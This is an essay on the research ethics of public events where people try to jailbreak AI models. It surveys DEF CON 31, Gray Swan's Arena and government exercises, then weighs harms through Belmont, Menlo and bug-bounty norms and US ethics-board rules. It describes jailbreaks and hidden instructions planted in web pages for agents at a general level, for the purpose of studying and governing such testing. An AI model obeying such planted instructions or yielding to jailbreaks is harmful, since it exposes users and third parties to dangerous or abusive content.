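# Research ethics for public events that deliberately elicit harmful AI outputs

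## What these events are and whom they can harm

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary to find its flaws. The US military coined the term for wargames in which some of its own people played the enemy. "Red" referred to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term from the military to computer security, where red teams break into networks to show what a criminal could do, and then to artificial intelligence. Red teaming a chatbot requires no special equipment. A tester types requests, called prompts, to try to get the model to produce something it should not, such as a racist tirade, a stranger's private details or directions for making a weapon.

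Companies that release AI models try to prevent harmful outputs with guardrails, which are training, filters and rules. An input that defeats these guardrails is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many different harmful requests.

Companies pay their own staff and contractors to hunt for jailbreaks. Since 2023, outside groups have also invited the public to do it, at conferences and online, often for prizes. Here, "elicitation event" means a public event whose participants deliberately try to draw harmful outputs from AI models. The organiser designs and runs the event and is responsible for its participants. It gets access to one or more models from the model owners, the companies or institutions that built them, and writes a set of challenges. Many organisers borrow the capture-the-flag format of hacking contests, with a board of tasks worth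 different numbers of points. A participant picks a task, works on the model, and submits the conversation once the attempt seems to have succeeded. A grader decides whether the submission counts. The transcript, the stored record of prompts and outputs, can then help the model owner repair the guardrails.

### The main formats

The best-known elicitation event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a large hacker conference, and was run by AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. According to their slide deck, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with the models over two and a half days, on 21 challenges. The models came from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, according to the organisers' Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Some tasks were nearly harmless, such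 as getting a model to do arithmetic wrongly or reveal a hidden credit card number. Others involved getting it to claim that one group of people is worth less than another, or to give detailed instructions for watching someone without their knowledge. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations, and graders accepted 2,702 of them. The three winners each received a graphics processor worth $4,500.

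The conference hosted a smaller successor a year later. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested a single model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, in an open-ended bounty. A panel from OLMo's safety programme paid participants who showed that the model's documentation needed correcting. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls this edition "less flashy and more procedural".

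Prize platforms run these events online instead of in a room. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, opened a jailbreaking contest in September 2024. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants, who made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. The company then turned the contest into an ongoing platform, the Arena. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people and that the relaunch in October 2026 included a $300,000 competition sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Participants now attack agents, which are AI systems that browse the web and take actions for a user, by hiding instructions in pages the agents will read.

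Public institutions have run gentler versions. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a national exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held in autumn 2024 as part of a pilot by the US standards institute, NIST. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and the 457 who did tried to make three models give harmful food advice, plan nonsensical trips or reveal the endings of films. Late that year, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, worked with the same nonprofit on an exercise about cultural stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that 54 specialists from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, took part in person and more than 300 people online. IMDA asked the specialists to write as ordinary users would, without hostile intent, and they still made 1,335 successful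 attempts in half a day. In a second edition, over 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

Vetted bounties are a borderline case, because the public may apply but only approved testers can take part. The clearest example is OpenAI's programme for biological risks, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to five fixed questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private and raised the reward to $50,000. Everyone admitted must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

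### Why organisers invite the public, and what critics reply

The DEF CON 31 organisers summarise their own findings in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Their main complaint was that if outsiders do not test a model, its makers do, and they choose the tests. Kennedy and colleagues make the complaint more specific. They argue that in-house testers often know too much about the system, sort harms into the developer's categories and ignore those that users would name, and are too similar to one another. Gray Swan's reason for involving outsiders is more practical. Nobody can predict what the public will do with a model after release, so the company lets a sample of the public use it in a controlled setting and measures the result.

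The best evidence for the public's usefulness concerns language and culture. In Singapore's 2024 challenge, prompts in regional languages produced 69.4 per cent of the successful attempts, and English prompts produced the rest. IMDA warns that the testers' fluency explains some of the gap, and calls all of its findings indicative only. Still, an English-speaking team at a company's head office would have been unlikely to find most of those failures. Graders are also limited by their backgrounds. After a trial event at Howard University, AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* concluded that no single person could grade everything, because its author had seen several submissions that he lacked the cultural knowledge to judge.

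Organisers also want participants to learn something. A practitioner interviewed for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, said that people who find they can get a model to say whatever they like begin to wonder whether they should trust it. This lesson is valuable, but participants can learn it without eliciting information about chemical weapons.

Critics doubt that these events achieve much. Gillespie and colleagues report that some call red teaming "security theater", meaning a performance of care that distracts from a product's hasty release. The official response to DEF CON 31 lends this criticism some support. In the month of the event, Alan Mislove of the White House science office wrote that it had demonstrated the value of external red teaming for finding new risks, but he also wrote that the organisers were still analysing the results. One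 student who took part told Singh and colleagues that the companies looked as if they were gathering feedback while "they're just harvesting data".

The evidence from these events is limited. Another of their interviewees compared red teaming to a rapid antigen test for COVID-19, where a positive result very probably means that the problem is there, but a negative result is almost no evidence that it is absent. An event can therefore prove that a guardrail fails, but never that it holds. Most events also cannot rank models. At DEF CON 31 the outputs carried no vendor labels, and the systems were not comparable, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied products with extra layers of filtering. A finding also changes nothing until a model owner acts on it, which depends on the company's goodwill, as Gillespie and colleagues point out. *Red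 Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that by focusing on technical flaws in models, testers neglect the organisations and decisions around them.

One argument for crowds has also weakened. The head of Gray Swan told Kahn that in 2024 clever amateurs could usually break any company's model within about a day, and that the Arena's top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become much harder to break, attacks on agents take more technical skill, and fewer people are able and willing to do the work. Gray Swan's head still thinks that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become competent fairly quickly.

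Whether the public adds anything depends on the challenge. People who have lived with a stereotype will recognise versions of it that a company's staff miss. Very few members of the public can tell a working method for making a nerve agent from a plausible wrong one, and a larger crowd mainly exposes more people to the answer. A crowd might still find a new way around the guardrails, but it may not need real weapons questions to do so.

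### How this differs from ordinary hacking, and who can be harmed

At an event that elicits harmful AI outputs, the finding is very often the harmful content itself, such as a slur or dangerous instructions, and somebody has to read it to know that the test succeeded. Hackers have looked for flaws in other people's products for decades with little concern that the flaws would upset them. A flaw in an insulin pump, for example, is typically a weak password or a coding mistake, which could be dangerous in the wrong hands but doesn't disturb the person who reads it. AI Village modelled its event partly on a lab at the same conference where hackers test medical devices, but says the main difference is that "we're asking for content that could harm people". Intentional hate speech also broke the conference's code of conduct, so AI Village had to ask permission before planning further.

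Some challenges use a harmless stand-in for the harmful output. In Singapore's 2026 challenge, participants won points by extracting planted "flags" from simulated apps, so success exposed no real person's data. Hate speech has no stand-in that anyone would accept as proof that a model can produce it.

A hacker also usually knows roughly what to expect, but a language model can produce something far worse than the participant was trying to elicit. At one of AI Village's preliminary events, someone mentioned their children's ages and an open-source model replied with an elaborate story about a child kidnapping. A participant could therefore encounter a painful subject despite carefully avoiding it.

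Participants are the most obvious people at risk. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans to spend 45 minutes drawing out stereotypes about people like themselves, students and graduates of less prestigious universities. Distress rose markedly, and five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Participants also came away with a sense of agency, and most wanted more time. The study shows that harm can occur in under an hour, even in a well-supervised session, whereas an AI Village author had written after DEF CON 31 that he knew of no red teamer whom a model's output had disturbed. The study was small, had no comparison group and recruited people whom the stereotype targets, so it cannot give a rate for a general crowd. According to *When Testing AI Tests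 Us* (2025), the hazard lies in the interaction with the model, so testers can be harmed by what they do as well as by what they read. For example, they may have to think like a harasser to get a model to produce harassment. Participants can also lose privacy, because people put personal experiences into prompts and the transcript keeps them.

Graders get less attention than participants but may have the worse job. Participants can drop a challenge and move to a lighter one, while graders have to read whatever is submitted, which is mostly material that someone thought bad enough to win. In the Howard trial, participants made a few hundred submissions in an hour, and about one grader for every five participants was enough to keep up.

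Harmful outputs can also reach bystanders, such as people at the next laptop, volunteers, cleaners and anyone in the queue who can see a screen. They have read no warning and may be young. DEF CON draws many teenagers, and Gillespie and colleagues note that the 2023 organisers had removed technical barriers so that novices and even children could take part.

These events can also harm people who don't attend. In one DEF CON challenge, participants held 566 conversations in which they tried to get a model to make realistic but false and defamatory statements about real people with Wikipedia pages. None of the people targeted had volunteered. A model that reveals a private address harms the person who lives there, whatever the participant intended, and circulating the transcript afterwards repeats the harm. Insults to a whole group harm its members in a similar way, although they name no individual.

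The most serious possible harm is to later victims, whom nobody can identify in advance. If an event produces usable instructions for a weapon or for stalking, and they leak or appear in a published dataset, someone may follow them. A jailbreak can spread in the same way and let strangers extract instructions that the participant never requested. Any single output may be very unlikely to cause harm, and for most challenges the damage would be slight. But chemical or biological weapons could kill many people, so that subject needs separate treatment.

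Model owners can also be harmed, mainly by embarrassment and by attacks that become public before there is a fix. According to AI Village, companies that had shown interest in a public test backed away after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 because journalists and users were publicising its failures so freely. Organisers owe model owners some protection, but less than they owe others at risk, because model owners can negotiate terms or refuse to take part, and they get free testing if they agree.

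Participants, graders and model owners can all give or withhold consent. Bystanders rarely get the chance, and people who are named in an output or later harmed by it never do. Getting a signed consent form from every participant therefore leaves much of the ethical problem unaddressed.

### An example: the Ashby contest

In a hypothetical event, Ashby University and a local nonprofit plan a two-day contest on campus for 300 participants, who will come in four shifts of 75. Twenty of them are 16 or 17 years old. Participants will test three chat models for a share of $20,000 in prizes, and 15 graders will judge their submissions. The challenges cover hate speech, self-harm, private data and chemical weapons.

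With all 15 graders on duty, each shift has one grader for every five participants, which was enough at Howard. But DEF CON 31 participants submitted nearly three conversations each. At that rate, participants at Ashby will submit about 850, or 57 per grader. Having two people check every submission would double that load.

The four areas endanger different people. Hate speech most affects participants and graders who belong to the groups it targets, and it is also the area where a varied public can contribute most. Self-harm content is dangerous for anyone in the room with a history of self-harm, which the organisers will not know about unless they ask, and the youngest participants need particular thought. The private data challenge could expose strangers' information unless Ashby plants invented records for participants to find. Chemical weapons might be the most dangerous area even if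 the topic upsets no one in the building, and it is the area where a crowd of 300 can contribute least.

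## Choosing an ethical framework: human-subjects research, security research and hacker norms

Anyone planning or approving an elicitation event can borrow from three ethical traditions. Scientists who study people have principles for protecting their subjects. Computer security researchers have extended those principles to harms that spread through software and networks. Hackers who report flaws in other people's products have their own norms, which depend heavily on the owner's permission. All three traditions predate these events and none fits them well, so an organiser who relies on just one will overlook someone the event could harm.

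### Human-subjects research

In 1974 a US law created a commission to work out the ethical principles behind research on people. Its members had in mind past abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers withheld an effective treatment from disadvantaged Black men in rural areas so as not to interrupt the study. The commission published its conclusions in 1979 as the Belmont Report (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*). According to *Four principles*, part of the digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*, the report is the intellectual basis for the Common Rule, the federal regulation that determines which research on people needs review and consent.

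The commission named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to decide, such as children. In practice it requires informed consent: volunteers must have enough information, understand it, and choose freely. The commission proposed telling people whatever a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know to decide. It also warned against undue influence, which includes excessive rewards. A large prize for the worst output could therefore undermine consent even if nobody pressures the participant.

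Beneficence is a duty to do no harm, maximise likely benefits and minimise likely harms. Researchers should judge separately how probable a harm is and how bad it would be. They should look for safer ways to get the same knowledge and ask whether they need human subjects. An organiser can likewise ask whether the event needs a crowd, since paid specialists or an automated test might find the same flaws.

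The principle of justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives the benefits. Researchers should not choose participants because they are easy to reach or manipulate, and should recruit adults before children. The principle is awkward to apply to university events, where students are the easiest people to reach, and to hate speech challenges, where the people best able to recognise the abuse are often the ones it hurts.

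The Belmont Report deals mainly with the people whom researchers study. It counts risks to their families and to society, but says that risks to the immediate subject will normally carry special weight. It sets no policy for social experiments, because the commission thought their problems might differ substantially from those of medical research. The report therefore gives organisers a lot of guidance on how to treat participants, but much less on people outside the event.

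### Security research

A doctor running a trial usually meets the people at risk, but a computer security researcher may never find out who they are. *The Menlo Report* (2012), written by a working group of researchers and lawyers funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted the Belmont principles to computing. Its main change was to propose that reviewers start by asking whether a project could harm humans, instead of whether it involved human subjects. For instance, somebody who studies malicious software on their own computer has no human subjects, but the software might escape and infect other people's machines. A chatbot is not a human subject either, but its outputs can still injure people.

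The working group kept the three older principles and widened each. Respect for persons now covers people whom the research affects but does not target. The working group added that one person's consent does not imply consent from other members of a group. A gay participant who agrees to elicit homophobic abuse therefore consents only for himself, and the organiser would need a separate justification for publishing the results.

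Under beneficence, researchers must assess risks and benefits for everyone affected, and the working group made researchers, not outside reviewers, responsible for finding those risks. Researchers should also prepare for rare but severe outcomes, with a list of people to contact if something goes wrong. Under justice, they may not target people for reasons unrelated to the research, but they may deliberately include people who are willing to take part or who understand the technical issues better. The group also applied justice to publication, because attackers may exploit a newly published flaw faster than defenders can repair it.

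The fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, is new. Researchers must find out which laws and contracts apply to their work, be open about their methods and results, and take responsibility for their actions. If laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, researchers need an ethically defensible reason for their choice and must accept the consequences.

All of this depends on stakeholder analysis, which means listing everyone the work could affect and working out what each stands to gain or lose. The Menlo Report lists researchers, research subjects, people who are not subjects, ordinary users, owners of networks and platforms, police, other government bodies, society as a whole and malicious actors. The working group included malicious actors because researchers should predict what criminals could do with the results, not because criminals' wishes deserve weight.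 The harm criminals could do may outweigh the benefit of the research.

### What security conferences require

The Menlo principles have influenced practice mostly through conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their work. USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, tightened its rules over two years. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024), for the 2025 conference, introduced new ethics guidelines and gave authors an extra page to discuss ethics. USENIX encouraged authors there to consider everyone affected, "not just the most obvious stakeholder". An ethics section was already compulsory that year, which surprised many authors, and USENIX rejected papers in the first round for lacking one.

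USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) went further and specified the method. The compulsory ethics appendix, of up to one page, now had to contain a stakeholder analysis unless the authors could justify another approach. They had to list the people and companies affected, including the research team, and describe separately how doing the research and publishing it would affect each one. They also had to state which harms they had reduced, which remained, and why they had decided to go ahead. The organisers could reject a paper unread if the appendix was missing or inadequate. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* reports that two other leading conferences, IEEE Security and Privacy and ACM CCS, have also stressed ethical review.

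Several of USENIX's 2026 guidelines would be useful even to someone who doesn't plan to write a paper. USENIX told authors that an ethics board's approval did not replace their own analysis, because boards are not expected to understand security research well. Authors also could not rely on similar past work to justify their own, so an organiser who followed the same rule could not defend a weapons challenge by pointing out that last year's event had one. Teams studying hate speech had to explain how they had looked after their own members and whether the most junior could make decisions that were right for them. USENIX called it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write about how others might avoid it. It added that the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it.

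In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied the four Menlo principles to their own study of the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a large hacking competition. The US defence research agency, DARPA, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025, and teams built automated systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The researchers identified three stakeholder groups: researchers and practitioners, including the competing teams and the organisers; the open-source community; and the companies whose language models the teams used. Under respect for persons, they gave all seven finalists draft sections to check, and under justice, they analysed every team by the same method. For law and public interest, they relied on coordinated disclosure, telling the owner of a flawed system first and publishing after an agreed delay. They also considered how useful their findings might be to attackers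 and the risk of burnout among teams that had worked for two years.

The example is a limited model for organisers. The ethics appendix covers the study, not DARPA's design of the contest, and several of the authors had competed in the contest or helped to run it. They answered the concern about misuse by arguing that the systems repair flaws as well as find them. Organisers of an elicitation event can't make quite the same argument, because finding a jailbreak doesn't also produce a repair. Even after the model owner fixes the model, any weapons instructions it has already produced remain just as dangerous.

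The contest's use of planted flaws is worth copying. Its organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves so that the language models could not have seen them in training, and a flaw planted in a test copy endangers nobody who uses the real software. The teams still found 25 real, previously unknown flaws, which the organisers and their partners had to report privately to the software's maintainers.

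### Hacker norms

Hackers have no founding document like the Belmont Report, but the rules of bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, are a good guide to their norms. Testers need authorisation from the system's owner, who sets the scope. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement*, for example, limit testers to sites they know GitHub operates and has put in scope. In return, GitHub treats research that follows its policy as authorised.

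Testers must also do as little damage as they can. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct*, which covers programmes for many companies, forbids taking an attack further than needed to show its impact unless the customer has agreed. The *CodeAI Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* tells testers to look at only the data needed to prove a flaw, and to stop and report at once if they find a user's personal information. Testers then report the flaw privately and wait to publish. At HackerOne they need the customer's explicit approval before making any details public, and they may never threaten to publish in order to get paid.

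HackerOne's penalties for breaking these norms give some idea of its priorities. Publishing a flaw without coordination leads to a final warning on the first offence and a permanent ban on the second. Unsafe testing leads to a permanent ban only on the sixth offence. HackerOne describes these as minimum penalties and can impose harsher ones, but the minimums are much stricter about embarrassing a customer than about endangering its systems.

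Participants get little protection. HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026) describe them as independent third parties and let a member harmed by a customer's programme seek a remedy only from the customer or whoever else caused the harm. Neither document offers support to a tester who finds something distressing, which is understandable when the finding is a coding mistake. HackerOne also bans obscene, explicit or violent content from its reports. An organiser who copied that rule unchanged would disqualify many successful submissions at an elicitation event.

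Some hacker communities take a wider view of whom they could harm. The Honeynet Project's *Code of Conduct* commits its members to considering everyone who may fall within the scope of their research, and to considering the privacy of suspects as well as innocent people. In commercial bug bounties, though, the ethical justification for testing is mainly the owner's permission.

### How the traditions handle a willing participant who endangers others

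| | Belmont Report | Menlo Report | Bug-bounty norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they protect | The people studied above all, then their families and society | Anyone the research could harm, including people who never deal with the researcher | The system's owner and its users |
| Who decides | Researchers propose, a committee reviews the risks, and each person chooses whether to take part | Researchers, who must find the risks themselves, with help from ethics boards | The owner, through the programme's published rules |
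| When consent is needed | Before a person takes part, in most cases | When the work could harm people whom researchers deal with or hold identifiable private data about; a board can waive it if the risk is minimal and asking is impracticable | Before testing, from the owner of the system or account |
| Dangerous knowledge | No specific rule; it counts among the long-term risks to society | Researchers weigh possible misuse before they publish | Testers keep the flaw private until the owner agrees to release it |

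The differences between these frameworks matter most when everyone taking part consents but the danger falls on other people. For example, an informed adult might freely try to get a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon, in a task that the organiser set and the model's owner approved. If the answer leaked, it could kill people who were never asked to accept that risk.

The Belmont Report says that respecting people means not obstructing their actions "unless they are clearly detrimental to others", and one answer on a locked computer may not be clearly detrimental to anyone. But the organiser, unlike a bystander deciding whether to interfere, invites people to take part and pays the winners. Participants have no right to a weapons question, so dropping the challenge takes no freedom from them, and their consent is a poor reason for keeping it. Whether the challenge is justified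 then depends on the balance of benefit and harm. The Belmont Report is less help with that, because it gives special weight to the research subject, who is hardly at risk here.

Under the Menlo approach, the organiser lists the possible victims from the beginning, along with the person who might use the answer against them. The organiser has to ask whether a less dangerous task would test the same guardrail, what would happen if the transcript leaked, and whether the finding is worth that risk. The working group offered no formula for weighing the finding against the risk. A small chance of many deaths is very hard to compare with a modest improvement in a chatbot, and two conscientious organisers could do the same analysis and reach opposite conclusions. USENIX acknowledged that weighing harms and protecting rights can lead to different decisions, and asked authors to explain which they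 had followed and why.

A company can authorise attacks on its own product, but it can't accept the risk of poisoning on behalf of strangers, so bug-bounty norms are wrong to treat the challenge as acceptable just because it is in scope and the owner has authorised it. However, they include a rule that the other two traditions lack, which is that testers must stop once they have shown the impact. Once a participant has shown that a model will answer, neither the participant nor the grader needs the full answer.

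The Menlo approach is therefore the best basis for deciding which challenges to run. The Belmont principles are more useful for recruiting and treating participants, and the bounty rules for telling them where to stop. If the three disagree about a challenge, the owner's permission and the participant's consent should count as necessary, but not as enough to justify a serious risk to people who were never asked.

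### Whether principles change anything without enforcement

The Menlo Report recommends no particular enforcement mechanisms, which invites the criticism that researchers will cite its principles and carry on as before. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), three members of the report's working group, wrote in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* that researchers compete to publish, win tenure and deliver on grants, and that these incentives can clash with ethics. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) noted continuing complaints that security research often gave too little consideration to ethics, perhaps because authors did not realise what their work could lead to.

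The working group answered that shared principles would make researchers' judgements more consistent and that standards of reasonable conduct would develop from there. This has partly happened. USENIX adopted the Menlo principles and made ignoring them grounds for rejecting a paper, which can set a researcher back by months. It has since relaxed its requirements. For the 2027 conference, the ethics appendix is optional, though strongly encouraged, because USENIX expects established methods to need only limited ethical analysis. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

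The criticism is mostly right for elicitation events. Conference reviewers read about an event only after participants have seen the outputs, and they never hear about events whose organisers publish nothing. A nonprofit with a sponsor and a fixed date has strong reasons to go ahead and may have nobody to stop it. Organisers can provide some enforcement themselves by writing the stakeholder analysis before registration opens and giving someone outside the team the power to remove a challenge. That person can justify a refusal by citing principles the organisers have already accepted.

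### A stakeholder analysis for Ashby

At Ashby, the organisers list everyone who could gain or lose from each of the four challenges. The list covers participants, graders, model owners and bystanders, as well as outsiders whom an output might insult, expose or injure. It also includes would-be attackers, because they might get hold of a transcript. The university's research safety officer, who has no part in running the contest, can strike out any challenge.

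The organisers keep the hate speech challenge because the groups it concerns would benefit from better guardrails, and participants from those groups can choose whether to work on it. Lecturers may not recruit their own students, who could find it hard to refuse. The organisers also note that no participant can agree on behalf of a whole group to the publication of insults. For the private data challenge, they plant invented records and tell participants to stop if they come across a real person's details, which removes most of the risk to strangers.

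Self-harm is harder to decide because of the 20 participants aged 16 or 17. Teenagers use chatbots too, and excluding them could mean missing failures that adults don't find. But the organisers have no evidence that they need minors for this, so for now they will follow the Belmont preference for adults before children and give the self-harm challenge only to adults.

The safety officer rejects the chemical weapons challenge as drafted, because a crowd adds little to this kind of testing and nearly all the danger falls on people outside the event. The organisers may propose a replacement if it tests the same guardrails without asking for real weapons instructions.

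## Deciding whether an ethics board must review the event

Ashby's safety officer can strike out a challenge only because the organisers agreed to allow it. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, can stop a study against the researchers' wishes, but only if the study falls within its remit. The Common Rule sets that remit for most American boards. Its text is in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), with the definitions in section 46.102 and the exemptions in section 46.104.

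Federal law requires a full review only if the event is research, its participants are human subjects, the rule binds the host, and no exemption applies.

### Whether the event is research

The regulation defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Most elicitation events are systematic, since they have set tasks, named models and a scoring scheme. Whether they count as research therefore usually depends on their purpose. An organiser who only passes the transcripts to three model owners so that they can repair their models is doing something close to quality control, while one who sets out to learn how chatbots in general fail is doing research. The University of Nebraska at Kearney's *Does my research involve human subjects?* takes a similar view of customer surveys and programme evaluations,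 which usually need no approval but may count as research if they are clearly intended to produce generalisable knowledge.

An activity that meets the definition of research counts as research, whatever it is called and whatever programme it belongs to. Publication alone does not determine whether an event is research, although a plan to publish general findings is strong evidence of the event's purpose. If organisers decide to write a paper only after seeing the results, the event itself may not have been research, but the analysis is. If the transcripts still include names, the organisers should ask a board before starting that analysis.

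### Whether participants are subjects or testers

A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening in their life or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, studies or generates. Everyone at an elicitation event interacts with the organisers and produces data, but they may not be human subjects, because the data may be about the chatbot rather than about them.

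A study has human subjects if it is even partly about people. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Is Your Interview or Survey Research "About Whom"?* gives two examples that fit these events closely. In one, researchers ask 30 soldiers to score two systems out of ten to find out which is better. The study is about the systems, so it has no human subjects. In the other, researchers collect the same kind of scores to find out how consistent the soldiers are as raters, which makes the soldiers subjects.

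By this reasoning, an organiser who reports that one model produced hate speech twice as often as another has studied models. Reporting that beginners prefer role-play, or that women found more sexist outputs than men did, counts as studying participants, and so does using a questionnaire to ask how the event made people feel. Graders can also become subjects. Contest organisers often want to know how far graders agree with each other, which is almost exactly the school's second example.

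Information that a researcher gets by interacting with someone can make that person a human subject even if the data is anonymous. Anonymity matters more for deciding whether an exemption applies, and for outsiders who analyse the records later. A team that receives old transcripts it had no part in collecting and cannot trace to anyone is generally not studying human subjects.

People who never attended the event may also count as human subjects. The University of Toledo's *Guidance for Human Subjects and Non-Subjects* (2025) explains that a third party is sometimes a subject, decided case by case according to whom the research is about. If a model reveals a real person's private details and researchers then study those details, that person could be a subject even without knowing about the contest. A bystander who glimpses upsetting text on a screen would not be a subject, because nobody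 is collecting information about them.

Whether an event needs review therefore depends mainly on its analysis plan and little on how dangerous it is. Two events could show the same slurs to the same people for the same length of time, and only the one that asked a demographic question would need board review. The test also gives organisers a reason not to measure participants' distress, because measuring it for a paper makes review more likely.

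### Which hosts the rule binds

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It normally doesn't apply to a company or club that uses its own money. It does apply to most universities, at least for their federal grants. An institution that does federally supported research on people, other than exempt research, signs a written commitment to follow the rule, called an assurance. OHRP, the HHS office that oversees assurances, says in its *Assurance Process FAQs* that an American institution may extend its assurance to all of its research on people, whoever funds it. Many universities cover all such research through their own policies, so a university organiser should read those before considering the funding source.

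Partnerships complicate the decision. OHRP generally considers an institution to be engaged in the research if its employees or agents obtain data about people by interacting with them, obtain identifiable private information, or obtain participants' consent. Telling people about a study is not enough, so a professor who only advertises a company's contest to students has not engaged the university, but one who signs participants in and collects their consent forms probably has. An institution that receives a direct HHS award for the research is also engaged, even if another organization's staff do all the work with participants.

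States and other countries can have their own rules, and the Common Rule does not override them. An online event that recruits abroad may need to comply with several sets of rules.

### Whether an exemption applies

The most promising of the eight exemptions covers "benign behavioral interventions". The subjects must be adults who agree beforehand, and researchers may collect only spoken or written responses, including typed ones, or recordings. The study must also meet one of three privacy conditions: researchers cannot readily identify subjects from the data, disclosure would not damage the subjects, or a board carries out a limited review of the privacy safeguards. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to do lasting damage, and researchers must have "no reason to think the subjects will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing".

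A capture-the-flag contest resembles playing an online game, which the regulation gives as an example of what can be exempt, but an advisory committee read the conditions for exemption narrowly in its 2017 recommendations to HHS. It limited the activity to a few hours on a single day. It considered a study built around computer games likely to be benign, depending on the games' content. It would not exempt a hypothetical study in which a simulated dating app rejects every subject, because many would feel humiliated even after the researchers explained. The committee also wanted researchers to consider the subjects and the setting when judging whether an activity is offensive.

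An event about film endings and silly travel plans, like the 2024 exercise in the NIST pilot, could probably qualify. One about hate speech or self-harm almost certainly could not. A small, familiar group of experienced hackers might know what they are signing up for and not take offence at a chatbot, but a public event admits strangers. A content warning on the registration page would also be written evidence that the organiser had reason to expect offence.

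The other exemptions are less useful. The exemption for surveys and interviews could cover an exit questionnaire, but not the contest, which is more than a survey. The exemption for normal educational practices covers research on teaching, and eliciting racist abuse would probably not count as a normal practice. Researchers who later study transcripts released by an organiser could use the exemption for publicly available records. If participants are under 18, researchers cannot use the benign-intervention exemption and can use the survey exemption only in limited cases.

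An event that is not exempt does not always need review by the full board. For certain kinds of research that carry minimal risk, a board can use a faster procedure with as few as one experienced reviewer. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's slurs count as minimal risk, since many people see slurs online every week. But after the South Korean study of stereotypes, the researchers recommended follow-up support for some participants, which suggests that taking part can cause more than everyday discomfort.

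### The Ashby contest under four hosts

If the Ashby organisers want to publish a paper on how chatbots fail, the contest is research no matter who hosts it. They could analyse only the models, or they could also ask participants about their age, ethnicity and experience and compare the tactics that different groups use.

| Host | Does the Common Rule bind it? | If the paper is only about the models | If it also analyses participants |
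|---|---|---|---|
| Company using its own money | No | No federal review | No federal review, unless a partner such as a university brings in its own board |
| University | Yes for federally supported research, and often for the rest through its own policy | Probably no review | Review, because no exemption covers the contest |
| Federal agency | Yes, if it has adopted the rule | Probably no review | Review, unless the work counts as a national security operation |
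| Volunteer group using donations | No | No federal review | No federal review, unless it takes federal research money or works with an institution that the rule binds |

The second version fails the benign-intervention test because 20 participants are 16 or 17 and because the hate speech challenge is likely to offend. Moving the minors to a separate event would therefore not be enough to exempt the contest. The time limit might not be a problem, since each person attends only one shift.

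A federal agency has less freedom than the others in most respects. The Social Security Administration's copy of the rule, for example, has the same benign-intervention wording, so a different agency would not apply a looser test. But the definition of research excludes authorised operational activities in support of intelligence, homeland security, defence and other national security missions, and each agency decides which of its activities those are. An agency could plausibly classify a chemical weapons challenge this way, so the most dangerous of Ashby's four areas might be the easiest to keep from board review.

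The word "probably" in the table matters because organisers are poor judges of their own case. At the Naval Postgraduate School, only the board's chair and vice-chairs may decide whether a project involves human subjects. A university organiser should describe the whole analysis plan to the board and get its answer in writing. A letter stating that a project is not human-subjects research means only that the project falls outside the board's remit, not that anyone has weighed the risks and found them acceptable.

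### Three disputed studies

Three online experiments show what can go wrong when a board's remit and a study's risks don't match.

*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2014) describes a way to measure web censorship around the world without recruiting volunteers in each country. Website owners added a short piece of code to their pages. Without visitors' knowledge, the code made their browsers try to load material from other sites that a government might be blocking, and reported whether it loaded. *Knowledge-Base Practicality for Cybersecurity Research Ethics Evaluation* (2020) describes the objection that people on harmless websites could receive censored content and get into trouble with their governments. Visitors' IP addresses, which European law treats as personal data, also went to the researchers without their consent.

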